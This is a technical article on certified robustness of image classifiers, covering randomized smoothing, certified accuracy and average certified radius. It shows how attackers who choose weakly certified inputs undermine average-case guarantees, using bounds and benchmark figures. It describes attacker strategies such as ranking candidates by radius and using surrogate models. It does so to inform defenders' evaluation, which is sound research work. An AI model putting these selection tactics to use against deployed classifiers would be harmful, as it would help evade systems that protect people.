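# Attackers who choose weakly certified inputs: what average certified robustness supports

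## Certificates, certified accuracy and the attacker's choice of input

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a label. Developers train it on labelled examples and then score it on a test set, which consists of other labelled examples not used in training. Even when a network scores very well, someone who knows its internals can usually take a photograph it labels correctly and change the pixels, too slightly for a human to notice, so that the network returns a different label. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example, and supplying such inputs to a finished model is called an evasion attack. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion among the main classes of attack on machine learning, along with poisoning (tampering with the training data) and attacks on privacy. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems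 are also vulnerable to evasion.

The obvious way to test a classifier's robustness is to attack it. A successful attack proves the classifier vulnerable at that input by producing a perturbation that fools it, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might still succeed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that three later papers showed to be weaker than first reported.

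A robustness certificate is a proof, about one classifier and one input, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the classifier's answer. That size is the certified radius, written R(x) for an input x. Within it, the proof covers every method of attack, including those not yet invented. But the proof holds for only one measure of size, most often the Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm), and a perturbation that is small by another measure can fall outside the radius. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel. A viewer would barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm.

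Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on how many inputs are robust and certificates as giving a lower bound. Suppose a tester has 100 correctly labelled images and, at a given perturbation size, breaks 40 of them with attacks and certifies 35. Then between 35 and 60 of the images are robust at that size, and whether the remaining 25 are robust is unknown.

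A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of label, and that the label may already be wrong. A classifier that returned "cat" for every picture would earn a certificate everywhere. The true labels would reveal this on a test set, but nobody has them in ordinary use.

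Published results mostly report certificates as averages over a test set. But an attacker may have some choice of which natural input to start from (one that occurs without adversarial perturbation, such as an ordinary photograph or file), and may choose one whose certificate is smallest or missing. How informative the average is against such an attacker depends on how certificates are computed, what the averages count, and how much choice the attacker has.

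### Randomized smoothing, step by step

The most popular way to certify large networks is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The most widely used procedure comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

Randomized smoothing starts with any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy of an input x, the program adds to each pixel an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ. The base classifier's label for that copy counts as one vote. The smoothed classifier's answer at x is the label that would win with an unlimited number of votes, and p_A is the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.

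To certify x, the program first runs a small batch of copies, 100 in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, only to guess which label wins. It then runs a large fresh batch, 100,000 in the same experiments, and counts how often that label comes up. The second batch has to be fresh because the votes that picked the winner would flatter it. From the count the program computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, a value that the true p_A exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If this bound is above one half, the certified radius is

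R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

with the lower bound standing in for p_A. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains, which means that it declines to answer.

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker limited to that radius could change a single pixel by 163 steps, or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps each, without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction.

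Because p_A is not known exactly, the certified radius is smaller than 0.64, by an amount that depends on the number of votes. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for σ = 1, which are halved here for σ = 0.5. With 90% of the votes for the winner, 50 votes certify a radius of 0.27, 100 votes certify 0.38 and 200 votes certify 0.45, all at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 votes the radius reaches about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, here 1.9, because a unanimous sample does not rule out a tiny share of copies that would be classified differently.

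The formula follows from geometry. When an attacker shifts x, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The certificate uses only the fact that the base classifier returns the winning label on 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues prove that, of all the regions that could hold that 90%, the one that loses the most votes from the shift is a half-space, a region with a flat edge at right angles to the direction of the shift. With p_A = 0.9, that edge lies 0.64 away from x. A shift of 0.3 towards it leaves the winning label with 75% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. Any other region keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's architecture, and smoothing therefore works on networks of any size.

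An attacker who uses almost the whole 0.64 can bring the vote close to a tie, and a system that counts only a limited number of copies will then often abstain. The certificate rules out a change in the winner of the ideal vote but does not guarantee that the system will keep answering.

Other certificates involve no sampling. Bound propagation starts from all the inputs the attacker could produce from x and computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each unit of the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label at the last layer is still higher than the highest possible score of every other label, the prediction is safe. A Lipschitz bound instead limits how fast the scores can change. If the predicted label leads by 3 points and a perturbation can shrink the lead by at most 10 points per unit of size, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the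 prediction. These proofs hold with certainty, whereas smoothing offers 99.9% confidence, but the ranges and limits they compute usually overstate what an attacker can do. Exact methods also exist, but Li and colleagues explain that exact verification is NP-complete, so its running time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network, and that unless P = NP no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact radius.

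### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

Researchers summarise certificates from any method over a test set in two main ways. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Plotted against r, it starts near the ordinary accuracy and never rises. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R(x) over the test set, with R(x) set to zero wherever the prediction is wrong or the system abstains. ACR reduces the curve to one number, which is convenient for ranking methods. Sun and colleagues looked at ten smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that modified the model and claimed a new best result, and found that eight reported ACR. They want the field to stop using the measure.

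ACR is the area under the certified-accuracy curve. An input with radius R(x) counts towards certified accuracy at every r from 0 up to R(x) and at none beyond, so in a test set of n inputs it adds a strip of height 1/n and length R(x) to the area. The strips add up to the sum of the radii divided by n, which is the mean radius. If CA(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r, then ACR = ∫₀^∞ CA(r) dr.

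Suppose a test set has four inputs with radii 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, where the zero comes from a wrong prediction. The mean is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. Certified accuracy is 75% up to radius 0.2, 50% from there to 0.6, 25% from there to 1.2, and zero beyond that. The area under this curve is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.5. Four inputs with a radius of 0.5 each would have the same ACR, but an attacker free to pick any input could choose one with radius 0 in the first set and only inputs with radius 0.5 in the second.

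The weakly certified tail is the set of inputs whose certified radius is below the claimed radius, including those with a certified radius of zero. If someone claims robustness at radius 0.5, the tail of the first test set contains two inputs, with certified radii of 0 and 0.2. The tail depends on the claim, so at a claimed radius of 0.1 it would contain only the input at 0.

### Why a radius can be zero or small

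Sometimes a small certified radius is accurate, and a perturbation just beyond it changes the model's answer. But an input can also have a small certified radius for reasons that have little to do with how close it is to such a change. These two kinds of input differ considerably in how useful they are to an attacker.

The classifier may mislabel an input even without a perturbation. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training networks to have large certified radii, splits the certified error into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but with too small a radius. Inputs in the first part get a certified radius of zero by convention, even if the smoothed classifier would keep its wrong label under large perturbations. An attacker can use these inputs without perturbing them. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test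 set attack, in which the attacker submits a natural input and hopes that the model errs.

An input can also score zero because the sampling was inconclusive. Suppose σ is again 0.5 and p_A is 0.6, so that the true vote supports a radius of 0.13. If 60 out of 100 copies vote for the winner, the lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.44, which is below one half, so the program abstains and the input scores zero. With the same classifier and vote share but 100,000 copies, the input gets a radius of 0.12. Cohen and colleagues saw this effect across a benchmark when they ran the prediction step, which takes less computation and only has to name the winner, on ImageNet photographs. It abstained on 12% of them with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, so most of the abstentions at 100 copies were due to using too few copies.

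The last possibility is that the proof is loose, which more sampling cannot fix. Part of the looseness in smoothing arises because the standard procedure treats every vote against the winner as if it went to one rival. Suppose the winner has 45% of the votes and no other label has more than 20%. The winner is clear, and the fuller formula of Cohen and colleagues, which also uses the runner-up's share, would give a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. The standard procedure counts 55% against the winner and abstains, however many copies it runs. A deeper source of looseness is that the certificate has to hold for the worst base classifier consistent with the votes, the one with the flat edge, and real networks are rarely that bad. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking images beyond their certified radii. Their attack succeeded on 17% of the images at one and a half times the radius and on 53%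 at twice the radius. These figures are minimums, because a failed attack does not rule out a successful one. Even so, they suggest that the answer does not generally flip just beyond the certified radius.

Apart from rare sampling failures, every input that an attacker can break with a perturbation of size r is uncertified at any radius above r, but many other uncertified inputs may be ones that no perturbation of that size would break. The uncertified share of the test set is therefore an upper bound on the share that an attacker could exploit, and a high bound can result from a weak classifier or a weak proof.

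### Four attackers

Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed, without much discussion, that the attacker is given a random draw from the data as a starting point and may only perturb it. Under that rule, a test-set average is the right number to report. They describe the usual robustness score as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". The practical cases they collect suggest that an attacker could be in at least four positions.

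An attacker may have a fixed input. For example, an attacker may want self-driving cars to misread the stop sign at a particular junction. The junction's protection then depends on the certificate for the car's view of that sign. The average over a test set of signs matters only as a rough guess at that certificate, assuming the junction is typical.

Other attackers must stay within a class of inputs but can choose any input in it. A malware author needs the detector to pass a program that does its damage, so harmless files are useless as starting points. But they can use any program that delivers the payload, and can write new ones. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such an attacker would take a random malicious file and make only small changes to it. A spammer who is happy for any advertisement to arrive has the same freedom, while one who must get a specific message through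 has to start from that message.

An attacker may also be able to choose from a pool of candidates. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from a building, have their faces in a database, and want to get any one member past the cameras. A group of eight can send whichever member the system recognises least reliably, so recognising the average member well is not enough to keep the group out, and the defence has to hold for all eight.

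The last attacker can search all natural inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found a harmless real case in an app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Its users posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They had no access to the model and presumably no expertise in machine learning, but tried pictures until one fooled the app. Cullen and colleagues observe that attackers in general need only one working example.

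The four positions are not strictly ordered by how much choice the attacker has. The malware author can choose from all possible malware, a far larger class than the banned group's pool of eight faces. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. That attacker must formally stay within a class, but the class is so broad that the position is close to a free search.

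Being able to choose the input also helps an attacker little if they cannot tell which inputs are weakly certified. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the certification procedure on each candidate and rank the candidates by radius. An attacker without a copy has to learn by submitting inputs, and the defender may limit how many. Cullen and colleagues worry about a third route, in which the system gives its certificates to anyone who asks, and they advise restricting them to people with trusted access to the model. Even with a complete ranking, the attacker only knows which inputs to try first, since some will have small radii because of a small vote count or a loose proof and will withstand attack.

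## Mathematical results: what an average guarantees under input selection

Let C be the certified accuracy at a claimed radius r. The weakly certified tail is then a fraction 1 − C of the inputs. An attacker who starts from one random test input lands in the tail with probability 1 − C, and an attacker who can choose among inputs lands there more often. We can calculate how much more often from C and a precise limit on the choice, mostly with elementary derivations.

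### Picking the weakest of several candidates

Suppose an attacker draws k natural inputs independently from the test distribution, computes the certified radius of each and starts from the input with the smallest radius. Each input is certified at r with probability C. Because the draws are independent, all k are certified at r with probability Cᵏ. This is an elementary derivation, not a published theorem about certificates.

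If C = 0.49 and k = 5, then Cᵏ is about 3%, so the attacker almost always finds an uncertified input. If C = 0.99 and the faces of the eight people banned from a building are like random draws from the test set, all eight would be certified 92% of the time. At the same C, an attacker with 100 candidates would find all of them certified only 37% of the time.

The weakest of k candidates has a radius of at least r exactly when all k candidates do, so its mean radius is ∫₀^∞ C(r)ᵏ dr, where C(r) is the certified accuracy at r. With k = 1, this is the ACR. For the earlier test set with radii 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, each equally likely at every draw, the mean is 0.5 for one candidate, 0.25 for the weaker of two and 0.06 for the weakest of five. A test set in which every input has a radius of 0.5 has the same ACR, but the mean radius of its weakest candidate is 0.5 for every k.

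Real candidates may not be independent. Consecutive frames of one video tend to be weakly or strongly certified together, so a hundred frames may give an attacker no better chance of finding an uncertified input than a few independent draws would. An attacker could also collect deliberately dissimilar inputs and do better than with independent ones. But as long as each candidate, taken alone, follows the test distribution, the chance that at least one of k candidates is uncertified is at most k(1 − C). This holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.

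Here k is the number of candidates an attacker can inspect, not the number of queries the defended system answers, so a query limit does not reduce k for an attacker with a copy of the model.

### Limiting how far the attacker can shift the mix

Counting candidates works for an attacker who draws from the test distribution, but not for a malware author, who writes new programs. The selection factor M covers both cases because it limits which inputs the attacker ends up with, however the attacker finds or creates them. If a kind of input makes up 1% of the test distribution, it can make up at most M% of the attacker profile. With M = 1, the attacker cannot select at all.

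The uncertified inputs are themselves a kind of input. Their share can therefore rise from 1 − C to at most M(1 − C), and it cannot exceed 1, so the bound is

min(1, M(1 − C)).

An attacker who can recognise uncertified inputs and increase their frequency by the full factor M reaches this bound. If M = 20 and the defender tolerates an uncertified share of 5%, 1 − C can be at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so C must be at least 99.75%.

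*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for ordinary classification errors. In its setting, an adversary reweights a dataset of n examples, giving no example more than 1/(αn) of the total weight. The highest error the adversary can produce is min(1, error/α), so at 90% accuracy the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of errors. Setting α = 1/M and counting "uncertified at r" as an error gives the bound above. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) derives the same expression for the probability of any event under a general distribution, so the formula does not require a finite dataset.

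Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study adversaries who reweight the data within a fixed distance of the original distribution. For a broad family of distances, they prove that the classifier with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case is already 100%. The proof requires only that the loss on each input be 0 or 1, so it also applies when the loss is 1 for inputs uncertified at r and 0 for the rest. Certified accuracy at the radius that matters therefore ranks classifiers correctly even against these attackers, although it can badly understate how often they reach an uncertified input.

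ACR has no such property. If the largest of the four radii above rises from 1.2 to 1.4, that test set has a higher ACR than the uniform one (0.55 versus 0.5), even though only half of its inputs are certified at radius 0.5, compared with all of the inputs in the uniform set.

The ranking also becomes useless when M is large. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that if every available model errs more often than the tail fraction α, they all receive the worst possible score. With M = 20, every classifier whose certified accuracy is 95% or less receives that score.

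Zhai and colleagues found that randomising the classifier partly gets around their formula. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and their errors overlap so little that at least four of the five are right on every example. If the system picks one model at random for each query, the error on the worst tenth of the data is 20%, compared with 100% for a single model. The same would hold for five certified classifiers with different weak inputs. But an attacker who can resubmit the same input needs only five tries on average to reach the classifier that is weak on it, so randomising helps mainly when the attacker has much to lose from a failed attempt.

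### What the average guarantees about one class

Hu and colleagues trace their result partly to the adversary's freedom to reweight anything. Many real attackers have a more structured choice, such as any input within one class. Suppose the class makes up a share π of the test distribution. Even if every uncertified input belongs to this class, they cannot amount to more than 1 − C of the whole, or (1 − C)/π of the class. The certified accuracy of the class is therefore at least

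1 − (1 − C)/π.

This follows directly from the selection bound with M = 1/π. For ten classes of equal size, the bound is 1 − 10(1 − C), which is positive only if C is above 90%. Below that, a class could have no certified inputs at all. With a thousand equal classes, the threshold is 99.9%.

| Certified accuracy C | Chance that all of 5 candidates are certified | Chance that all of 100 candidates are certified | Largest uncertified share at M = 20 | Guaranteed certified accuracy of a class with π = 0.1 |
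|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3% | below 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | below 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% | 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 20% | 90% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 78% | 5% | 97.5% |

The average limits how many classes can be poorly certified. With C = 80% and ten equally sized classes, the uncertified shares of the classes add up to 2, so at most four classes can be half uncertified or worse. The average does not identify those classes, and how unevenly the uncertified inputs are spread over classes has to be measured.

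If an attacker can also select inputs within the class, the two factors multiply. With π = 0.1, choosing the class contributes a factor of 10, so a further factor of 20 inside it gives an overall M of 200. Keeping the uncertified share to 5% would then require an average C of 99.975%. If the defender has measured the class separately, the factor of 10 no longer applies, and an average C of 99.75% within the class is enough. Most of this difference comes from not knowing where the uncertified inputs are, and a defender can find that out without changing the classifier.

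### The mean radius of the weakest inputs

Certified accuracy describes one radius at a time. To describe the weak end of the whole distribution, sort the test inputs by certified radius, take the weakest share α and average their radii. In symbols this is

(1/α) ∫₀^α q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the radius that separates the weakest share t of the inputs from the rest. Investors use the same measure for losses and call it conditional value at risk (CVaR): the average loss in the worst α of cases.

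With α = 1/M, this tail mean is the lowest mean radius an attacker with selection factor M can reach. The attacker reaches it by giving the weakest 1/M of the inputs M times their normal weight and the rest none. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) sets out this equivalence for losses, and it carries over to radii by taking the lowest values instead of the highest. In the test set with radii 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the tail mean is 0.5 at M = 1, 0.1 at M = 2 and zero at M = 4.

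The tail mean is zero when at least 1/M of the inputs have radius zero. For example, a classifier that errs or abstains on 20% of natural inputs has a tail mean of zero at M = 5, however large its other radii are.

A published ACR gives at best a weak lower bound on the tail mean, and it gives one only because radii have a ceiling, about 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Suppose the ACR is 1.0 and M = 2. The stronger half of the inputs can contribute at most 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 to the average, so the weaker half must contribute at least 0.05, and its mean radius must be at least 0.1. For M above about 2.1, the same ACR no longer guarantees a tail mean above zero. At M = 20, the ACR would have to exceed 95% of the ceiling to guarantee one.

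ACR is almost as uninformative about certified accuracy. With an ACR of 1.0, twice the claimed radius of 0.5, as few as about 36% of inputs may be certified at 0.5. This happens when the certified inputs all have the maximum radius of 1.9 and the others fall just short of 0.5, which makes the certified share (1.0 − 0.5)/(1.9 − 0.5).

### Unlimited choice

If C is below 1, Cᵏ approaches zero as k grows, and min(1, M(1 − C)) reaches 1 once M is large enough. A single uncertified input defeats the guarantee against an attacker who can search without limit. Even C = 1 over the test distribution would not be enough, because an unlimited search includes inputs that this distribution never produces.

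However, not every uncertified input is exploitable. If attacks succeed on a share a of the test inputs at radius r, the exploitable share lies between a and 1 − C. With k independent candidates, the chance that at least one is exploitable lies between 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ and 1 − Cᵏ. In the earlier example, where a tester broke 40 of 100 images and certified 35, the chance with five candidates is between 92% and 99.5%, so tighter proofs would barely change the conclusion. If a is 0.2% and C is 99%, the chance with a hundred candidates is between 18% and 63%, and a tighter proof could change the conclusion a lot.

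### How many test inputs a claim needs

These formulas all assume that C is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from a test set. If the true uncertified share is u, the probability that n independent test inputs are all certified is (1 − u)ⁿ. When all n are certified, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any u that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on u of about 3/n. Showing that u is at most 0.25%, the target in the M = 20 example, therefore takes about 3 / 0.0025 = 1,200 test inputs if all are certified. If one is uncertified, the standard exact interval for a proportion requires about 1,900, and if two are, about 2,500.

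A test of 500 inputs without a failure bounds the uncertified share at 0.6%, which an attacker with M = 20 could raise to 12%. Larger tests take longer. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites about 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph for standard smoothing on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, 1,200 photographs take about 37 hours, which is practical for a one-off assessment, and newer cards are faster.

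Making a claim about every class multiplies the number of test inputs needed. To show with 95% confidence that all ten classes have a certified accuracy of at least 95%, a tester can allow each class a tenth of the 5% error probability. Each class then needs 104 inputs without a failure, or 1,040 in all.

If all n inputs a tester inspects are certified, the uncertified share could still be 3/n, and an attacker who then inspects n fresh inputs would find an uncertified one with 95% probability. To hold that probability to 5%, with 95% confidence, the tester has to inspect about 58 inputs for every candidate available to the attacker. If the attacker has 100 candidates, the tester needs about 5,800 inputs, all of them certified. A few thousand test images therefore cannot support a strong claim against an attacker who inspects a few thousand.

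The test inputs also have to come from the distribution M refers to, and the developer must not have used them to tune the classifier. If the test distribution contained no photographs taken at night, a perfect score on 1,200 clear daytime photographs supports no claim about an attacker who can use nighttime ones.

### Bounds that limit how far the distribution may move

The selection factor is one of several ways to limit how much the attacker profile differs from the test distribution. Work on distributional robustness, which seeks guarantees that still hold when the data changes, usually sets a maximum distance between the two distributions and bounds the worst average loss over all distributions within that distance.

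Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. Their bound needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals and works for any bounded loss, so a tester can plug in "uncertified at r". If u is the uncertified share on the test distribution and ρ the largest allowed distance, the worst share is

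u + 2(1 − ρ²)√(s·u(1 − u)) + s(1 − 2u), with s = ρ²(2 − ρ²),

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √u. For u = 1% this gives 5.7% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at 0.2. Raising the uncertified share from 1% to 20%, as M = 20 allows, takes a distance of at least 0.26.

The two limits differ most when u = 0. The selection bound is then zero for every finite M, because multiplying a frequency of zero leaves it at zero. The Hellinger bound at distance 0.2 is still 7.8%, because an attacker within that distance can put 7.8% of the profile on inputs that never occur in the test distribution. The Hellinger assumption is more realistic for an attacker who can create new kinds of input.

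The general bound of Weber and colleagues is pessimistic for attackers who can choose a class but cannot select inputs within it. Suppose there are ten equal classes, 5% of all inputs are uncertified, and such an attacker uses a single class. The class formula limits the uncertified share of the attacker's inputs to 50%. This attacker is at a Hellinger distance of 0.83 by Weber and colleagues' formula for changes in class frequency, and their general bound at that distance is 99%. They acknowledge the gap, which arises because the general bound covers every change of that size, not only changes in class frequency.

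A second group of bounds uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a classifier that labels one noisy copy of each input, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an attacker may move inputs by ε on average, accuracy falls by at most the probability that a standard normal distribution assigns to the range between −ε/(2σ) and ε/(2σ). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 8 percentage points. The bound holds even if the attacker leaves well-protected inputs alone and concentrates all the movement on fragile ones, which an ordinary certificate with a fixed radius does not allow for.

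This bound works well for attackers who perturb some inputs more than others, but poorly for attackers who choose different starting inputs. Replacing one photograph with another counts as a perturbation as large as the distance between them. If two colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels differ by a typical 0.1 in each colour value, they lie about 39 apart, so swapping 1% of the inputs uses an average budget of 0.39. At σ = 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy then falls by 30 points, although the swap can change at most 1% of the answers. Kumar and colleagues also define the distance between inputs with different labels as infinite, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who makes one class more common.

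Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, likewise use a Wasserstein limit. They object that certificates for single inputs don't show how the classifier performs on the population, and they bound the worst average loss by penalizing the attacker for each unit of movement. Their bound covers populations close to the original one, so it has the same difficulty with an attacker who replaces the inputs altogether.

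Kumar and colleagues criticise measures like the Hellinger distance because they reach their maximum as soon as two distributions stop overlapping, which even tiny perturbations can cause. Here, M only has to describe the natural inputs the attacker starts from, and the certificate covers the perturbation. The criticism would be a serious problem if M had to describe the finished adversarial examples.

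### When a limit on selection is credible

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, doubt that such a limit exists. They argue that an attacker who can alter each image only slightly may still be free to choose which images to attack. Their attack concentrates on vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, it cut a network's accuracy under attack from 53.38% to 19.78%. The failure rate was already 47%, so a selection factor of 1.72 would be enough to produce this drop. Even a strict limit on M gives little protection when the average is this weak.

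A limit on M is easiest to defend when it comes from the attacker's situation. An attacker who has to use one particular stop sign cannot select inputs. If the attacker takes the weakest of k random draws, M is at most k, because the chosen input can be of a given kind only if at least one of the draws was. Conversely, *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows that an attacker can imitate any profile with selection factor M, except with probability δ, by inspecting M × ln(1/δ) draws. The attacker keeps each draw with a probability proportional to how much more common it should become. For M = 20 and δ = 5% this takes 60 draws, so anyone who assumes M = 20 has to explain why the attacker could not inspect a few hundred inputs.

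Mathematicians sometimes justify a limit by assuming that random noise blurs the adversary's choice. Block and Polyanskiy warn that the resulting factor may be infinite, or too large to be useful in high dimensions. Photographs have many dimensions, so this argument is unlikely to justify a small M for image classifiers. Estimating the limit from data is no easier. Weber and colleagues describe measuring the Hellinger distance in realistic cases as largely an open problem, and a defender usually has no sample of a future attacker's inputs.

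Inspection time also limits the attacker, but only weakly. At 110 seconds per photograph, 60 candidates take under two hours. The attacker doesn't need a proof for each candidate, and a rough ranking from 100 noisy copies takes about a thousandth as long as using the usual 100,000. For larger searches, an attacker who has the model could train a surrogate like the one Park and colleagues built for defenders, which estimates the radius in a single pass through a network. They put the break-even point at about 100,000 inputs.

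Hiding the radii from the attacker helps more. An attacker who cannot tell which inputs are weak again has a chance of 1 − C for each starting input, however many are available. Most attackers would have partial information, because they could see features such as lighting or file type that correlate with small radii. Li, Namkoong and Xia give a way to model these attackers. The adversary may reweight only certain chosen attributes, and the relevant loss is the average over inputs that share the same attributes.

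Suppose 10% of the photographs were taken at night, and 12% of those are uncertified, compared with 2% of the daytime ones. The overall uncertified share is then 3%. An attacker who sees the radii and has M = 20 could raise it to 60%, while one who knows only the time of day could raise it to at most 12%, by submitting only night photographs. The 12% figure is safe to use only if the attacker cannot distinguish among night photographs. Capping the share of night photographs would not stop an attacker with a copy of the model from picking the ones with the smallest radii.

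Li, Namkoong and Xia also suggest that, when nobody can justify a particular limit, a defender can fix the worst acceptable loss and calculate how small a subpopulation can be before its loss exceeds that level. For certificates, a defender who tolerates an uncertified share t can accept a selection factor of at most t/(1 − C). With t = 5%, this maximum is 5 when C = 99%. When C = 95%, it is 1, which leaves no room for selection. The defender can publish the maximum and let others judge whether an attacker could exceed it.

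Selection can undermine the certificates themselves if they are valid only on average. Park and colleagues calibrate their surrogate on inputs from the test distribution, so its radius is valid with a stated probability for a new input from the same distribution. If 1% of its radii are too large on that distribution, an attacker with M = 20 could raise the share to 20%. Standard smoothing avoids this because its 99.9% confidence holds for each input separately and comes from fresh noise at each run, whereas a surrogate that overestimates an image's radius will do so every time.

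## Benchmark measurements: how certified radii are spread over test inputs

Benchmark papers report values for C, the certified accuracy at the claimed radius, which the bounds on input selection require. Their certified-accuracy curves also show how the radii are spread. A curve's height at radius 0 is the share of inputs with a correct label and a conclusive vote, and all other inputs have a certified radius of zero. The drop between two radii is the share of inputs whose certified radius lies between them.

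Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy at a range of radii for an ImageNet classifier with noise level σ = 1. It is 43.6% at radius 0, 37.8% at 0.5, 32.6% at 1.0 and 9.0% at 3.5. So 56.4% of the photographs have a radius of zero, 5.8% have one between 0 and 0.5, and 9.0% have one between 3.5 and about 3.8, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at this σ. The average certified radius (ACR) is 0.875, but only 5.2% of the photographs have a radius between 0.5 and 1.0. At a claimed radius of 0.5, about nine-tenths of the weakly certified photographs have a radius of zero.

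An attacker choosing from this test set would rarely need to look for an input with a small but positive certified radius, because the model already misclassifies many of the inputs whose radius is recorded as zero.

### ImageNet results since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These four numbers do not describe one classifier, because the authors picked the best noise level for each radius. The classifier behind the 49% used σ = 0.25 and cannot certify anything beyond a radius of about 0.95. The one behind the 12% used σ = 1 and had an ordinary accuracy of only 44%. (Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2.0. That must be a slip, since no radius at that noise level can exceed about 1.9, and the figure matches the σ = 1 classifier.)

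The 2025 comparison by Sun and colleagues covers different methods of training a ResNet-50. With the best method and noise level chosen for each radius, certified accuracy is 55.8% at radius 0.5, 44.0% at 1.0, 27.0% at 2.0 and 20.4% at 3.0. Accuracy at each radius has risen by seven or eight points in about six years.

Larger gains came from placing a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites 71% at radius 0.5 as the best ImageNet result at the time, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes diffusion denoisers as the state of the art. A classifier at 71% leaves 29% of the photographs uncertified, and an attacker with a selection factor of 3.5 could use only those photographs, whereas a factor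 of 2 was enough in 2019.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures, but its radii use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reports 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 3/√3072, or about 0.05. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its radii are proven for the real network only if they account for the approximation's error.

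### How a poor classifier can have a high average

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can reach any ACR, however high, if it collects enough votes. With K classes, at least one class makes up 1/K of the test set or more. A classifier that always names this class is right about all of its members, and every noisy copy agrees. If N is the number of copies and α the allowed error probability (0.001 for 99.9% confidence), the lower confidence bound on p_A is α^(1/N), so the ACR is at least

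(1/K) · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and this expression grows without limit.

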